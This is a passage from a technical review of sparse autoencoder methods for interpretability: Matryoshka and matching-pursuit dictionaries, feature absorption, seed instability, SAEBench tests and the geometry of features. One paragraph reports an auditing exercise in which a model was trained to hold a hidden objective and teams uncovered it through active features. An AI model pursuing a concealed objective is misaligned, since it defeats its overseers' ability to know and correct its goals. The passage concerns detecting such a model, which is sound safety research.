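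The results were less encouraging for models of chess and Othello, where researchers know which features of the board an ideal dictionary would contain. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the known features about as well as other designs when few entries were active, and slightly worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the chess model has only 512 dimensions, so many active entries take up a large share of its capacity. That could explain the slightly worse results with many active entries, but not the lack of improvement with few.

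A Matryoshka dictionary also orders its entries roughly from general to specific, but it doesn't specify which general entry each specific one belongs to. The researcher chooses the number of levels and their sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that training doesn't guarantee the same useful entries across runs or sparsity levels.

### Choosing entries one at a time

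Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all the activations at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that explains a vector step by step:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the entry whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Subtract the remainder's projection onto that direction, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps.

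After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the entry just chosen. This suits a hierarchy in which vectors at different levels are perpendicular but vectors at the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues call this property conditional orthogonality, an idea they took from Park and colleagues' work on categories.

One experiment compared sparse autoencoder designs on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were general, and three of those had three more specific child concepts each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed parents into children but preserved the similarities among concepts at the same level. Matryoshka autoencoders kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative cosine similarities that weren't in the data. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarities within each level when concepts at the same level overlapped little or moderately, but did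 worse when they overlapped a lot.

The negative cosines may follow from the Matryoshka loss. Suppose every animal text is about one of three equally common kinds, with perpendicular directions. If a small dictionary has a single entry for all of them, the best direction for it is the shared animal direction $a$ plus the average of the three. Each kind is then left with two thirds of its own direction minus a third of each of the others, and these remainders have cosines of −0.5 with each other. This is a distortion if the true features are the original directions. But subtracting the same average from each direction doesn't change the differences between them, so a researcher interested only in how the kinds differ would lose nothing.

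The rule for choosing entries doesn't prevent absorption by itself. If the dictionary contains the merged dog entry, the algorithm chooses that entry first, because its dot product with $a + d$ is 1.41, compared with 1 for the animal entry. Any advantage must come from which entries the autoencoder learns.

Costa and colleagues tested real networks mainly on images. In four vision models, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than other designs with the same number of active entries. In CLIP, a model of images and captions, matching pursuit found more entries that responded to both, whereas ordinary autoencoders mostly learned separate entries for each. But better reconstruction doesn't show that the entries are the model's own concepts, and the artificial test had the structure that matching pursuit assumes. Costa and colleagues present the design as a tool for studying such structure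 rather than a better autoencoder. Their results for language models are preliminary.

### Dictionaries with explicit parents and children

Some later designs learn which entries are parents and which are children. A common way to find parent-child pairs is to check whether one entry is active only when another is. Cao (2026), in *Tree SAE*, shows that this check often links unrelated concepts. For instance, an entry for English text would seem to be the parent of nearly every entry for an English phrase. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a condition on how parent and child contribute to the reconstruction, and reports learning hierarchical pairs much better than existing autoencoders did. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes a similar design by Luo and colleagues that jointly learns the entries and the links between them.

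*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem, in which a dictionary has one shared entry for fruit and no separate entries for apples, bananas and pears. It derives a boundary between the conditions that favour a shared entry and those that favour specific ones. In autoencoders trained on Pythia-160m, groups of related concepts followed the predicted order, including held-out groups from WordNet. Interventions along parent and child directions had comparable effects, so the influence on the model seemed to come from the family's subspace rather than from a particular parent entry.

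### Are the entries real units?

Dictionary entries depend heavily on arbitrary choices in training, which suggests that they are not the basic parts of a model's representations. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds. Two autoencoders with 131,000 entries each, trained on a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Autoencoders with the summed penalty were more stable than those with TopK.

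The concepts an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and others that when the number of entries doubles, only a third of those in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely. Many entries can also be broken into parts. Chanin and colleagues mention an entry for "Einstein" that a second autoencoder split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

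The entries could still be meaningful despite these results. A model may have more features than the dictionary has entries, so different runs could find different subsets of the features. But this wouldn't explain why so many entries in a larger dictionary are versions of entries in a smaller one.

In another control, reported in 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated test rated the resulting entries about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of its input, so an entry can respond to a particular word without the model having learned anything about it. The finding mainly weakens interpretability ratings as evidence of learned concepts. It doesn't undermine tests such as Chanin and colleagues' removal of the "short" entry,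 which depend on the model's ability to answer correctly.

SAEBench, the benchmark that adapted the RAVEL task, includes more demanding tests. Besides absorption, Bussmann and colleagues used three of them:

- **Sparse probing** checks whether the single best entry can predict a label, such as a text's topic or language, in 35 classification tasks.
- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every nurse is female. Removing the entries for gender should make the classifier better at identifying professions.
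- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the entries for one class. This should reduce the accuracy of that class's probe and leave the other classes' probes unaffected.

Matryoshka autoencoders did considerably better than the six other designs on the last two tests, which measure disentanglement. On sparse probing, they did best when few entries were active. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, the Matryoshka autoencoders' scores mostly improved or held steady, while the other designs' scores often fell. So an ordinary autoencoder can reconstruct better while separating concepts less well. However, both disentanglement tests measure the effect on added classifiers, not on the language model's own answers. RAVEL measures the effect on the model's answers, and a sparse autoencoder scored no better on it than leaving the model unchanged.

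Defenders of the method have two main replies. Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption and similar failures come from a short-sighted training objective rather than a basic limit, because a simple change removed most of the absorption. Their argument is persuasive for absorption but doesn't address the dependence on random seeds. The other reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a practical way to break up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Li and colleagues mention an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team quickly succeeded by checking which features were active when the model was prompted to behave in concerning ways, then finding training texts that activated the same features.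 A feature that misses some cases can still lead an investigator to the right texts, but using it as an alarm would be risky.

### How features are arranged

Li and colleagues also studied how the directions in a dictionary relate to each other. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 entries in layer 12 were active within the same 256 tokens. They grouped the entries by how often they occurred together, without using their directions. Entries in the same group tended to be close together in activation space. One group was active mostly on code and mathematics, and others on dialogue or scientific papers. The agreement between groups and directions was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. This rules out chance but is a poor measure of how strong the relation is, because even a modest relation becomes very significant with so many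 entries.

Absorption may account for part of the pattern. If the entries for dogs and cats have both absorbed the animal direction $a$, their directions are $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the cosine between them is 1/2 even if $a$, $c$ and $d$ are all perpendicular. The arrangement of a dictionary therefore reflects the autoencoder's training as well as the model. Repeating the analysis with a Matryoshka dictionary could test whether absorption contributes to the pattern.

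The directions were also spread unevenly. When Li and colleagues ranked the principal axes by variance, the variance fell roughly as a power of the rank. The drop was steepest in the middle layers, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12, compared with about −0.25 in the first and last layers they reported. They suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions, but they leave the cause open.

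They had less success looking for parallelograms of the "man, woman, king, queen" kind among the dictionary entries, where they found mostly noise. Clearer shapes appeared in the model's own early activations, but only after they removed directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length. They did this with linear discriminant analysis fitted to the known relations, so some improvement was to be expected.

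Some concepts may not be separate in the model to begin with. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied this without sparse autoencoders. They made 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. They then compared the positions of 360 words on these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 in two Llama models.

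Axes whose ratings were correlated in the survey also pointed in similar directions in the models. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45 percent of the variance among the axes in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. If the axes were perpendicular and of equal length, three dimensions would account for about 9 percent. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one axis, the model's ratings of it on other axes changed in proportion to the cosine between those axes and the steered one. For example, steering "piano" toward "beautiful" also tended to move it toward "soft". Steering had much weaker effects in the larger model, both on the steered axis and on the others.

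Bussmann and colleagues count low cosines between dictionary entries as a sign of less composition, but if "beautiful" and "good" overlap in the model, faithful entries for them should overlap too. Or the model could have one direction for "good" and another for what is distinctive about beauty, and the antonym pairs could combine them. A sparse autoencoder might then separate the two, as it ideally would "animal" and "dog". Kozlowski and Boutyline's measurements are compatible with both possibilities.
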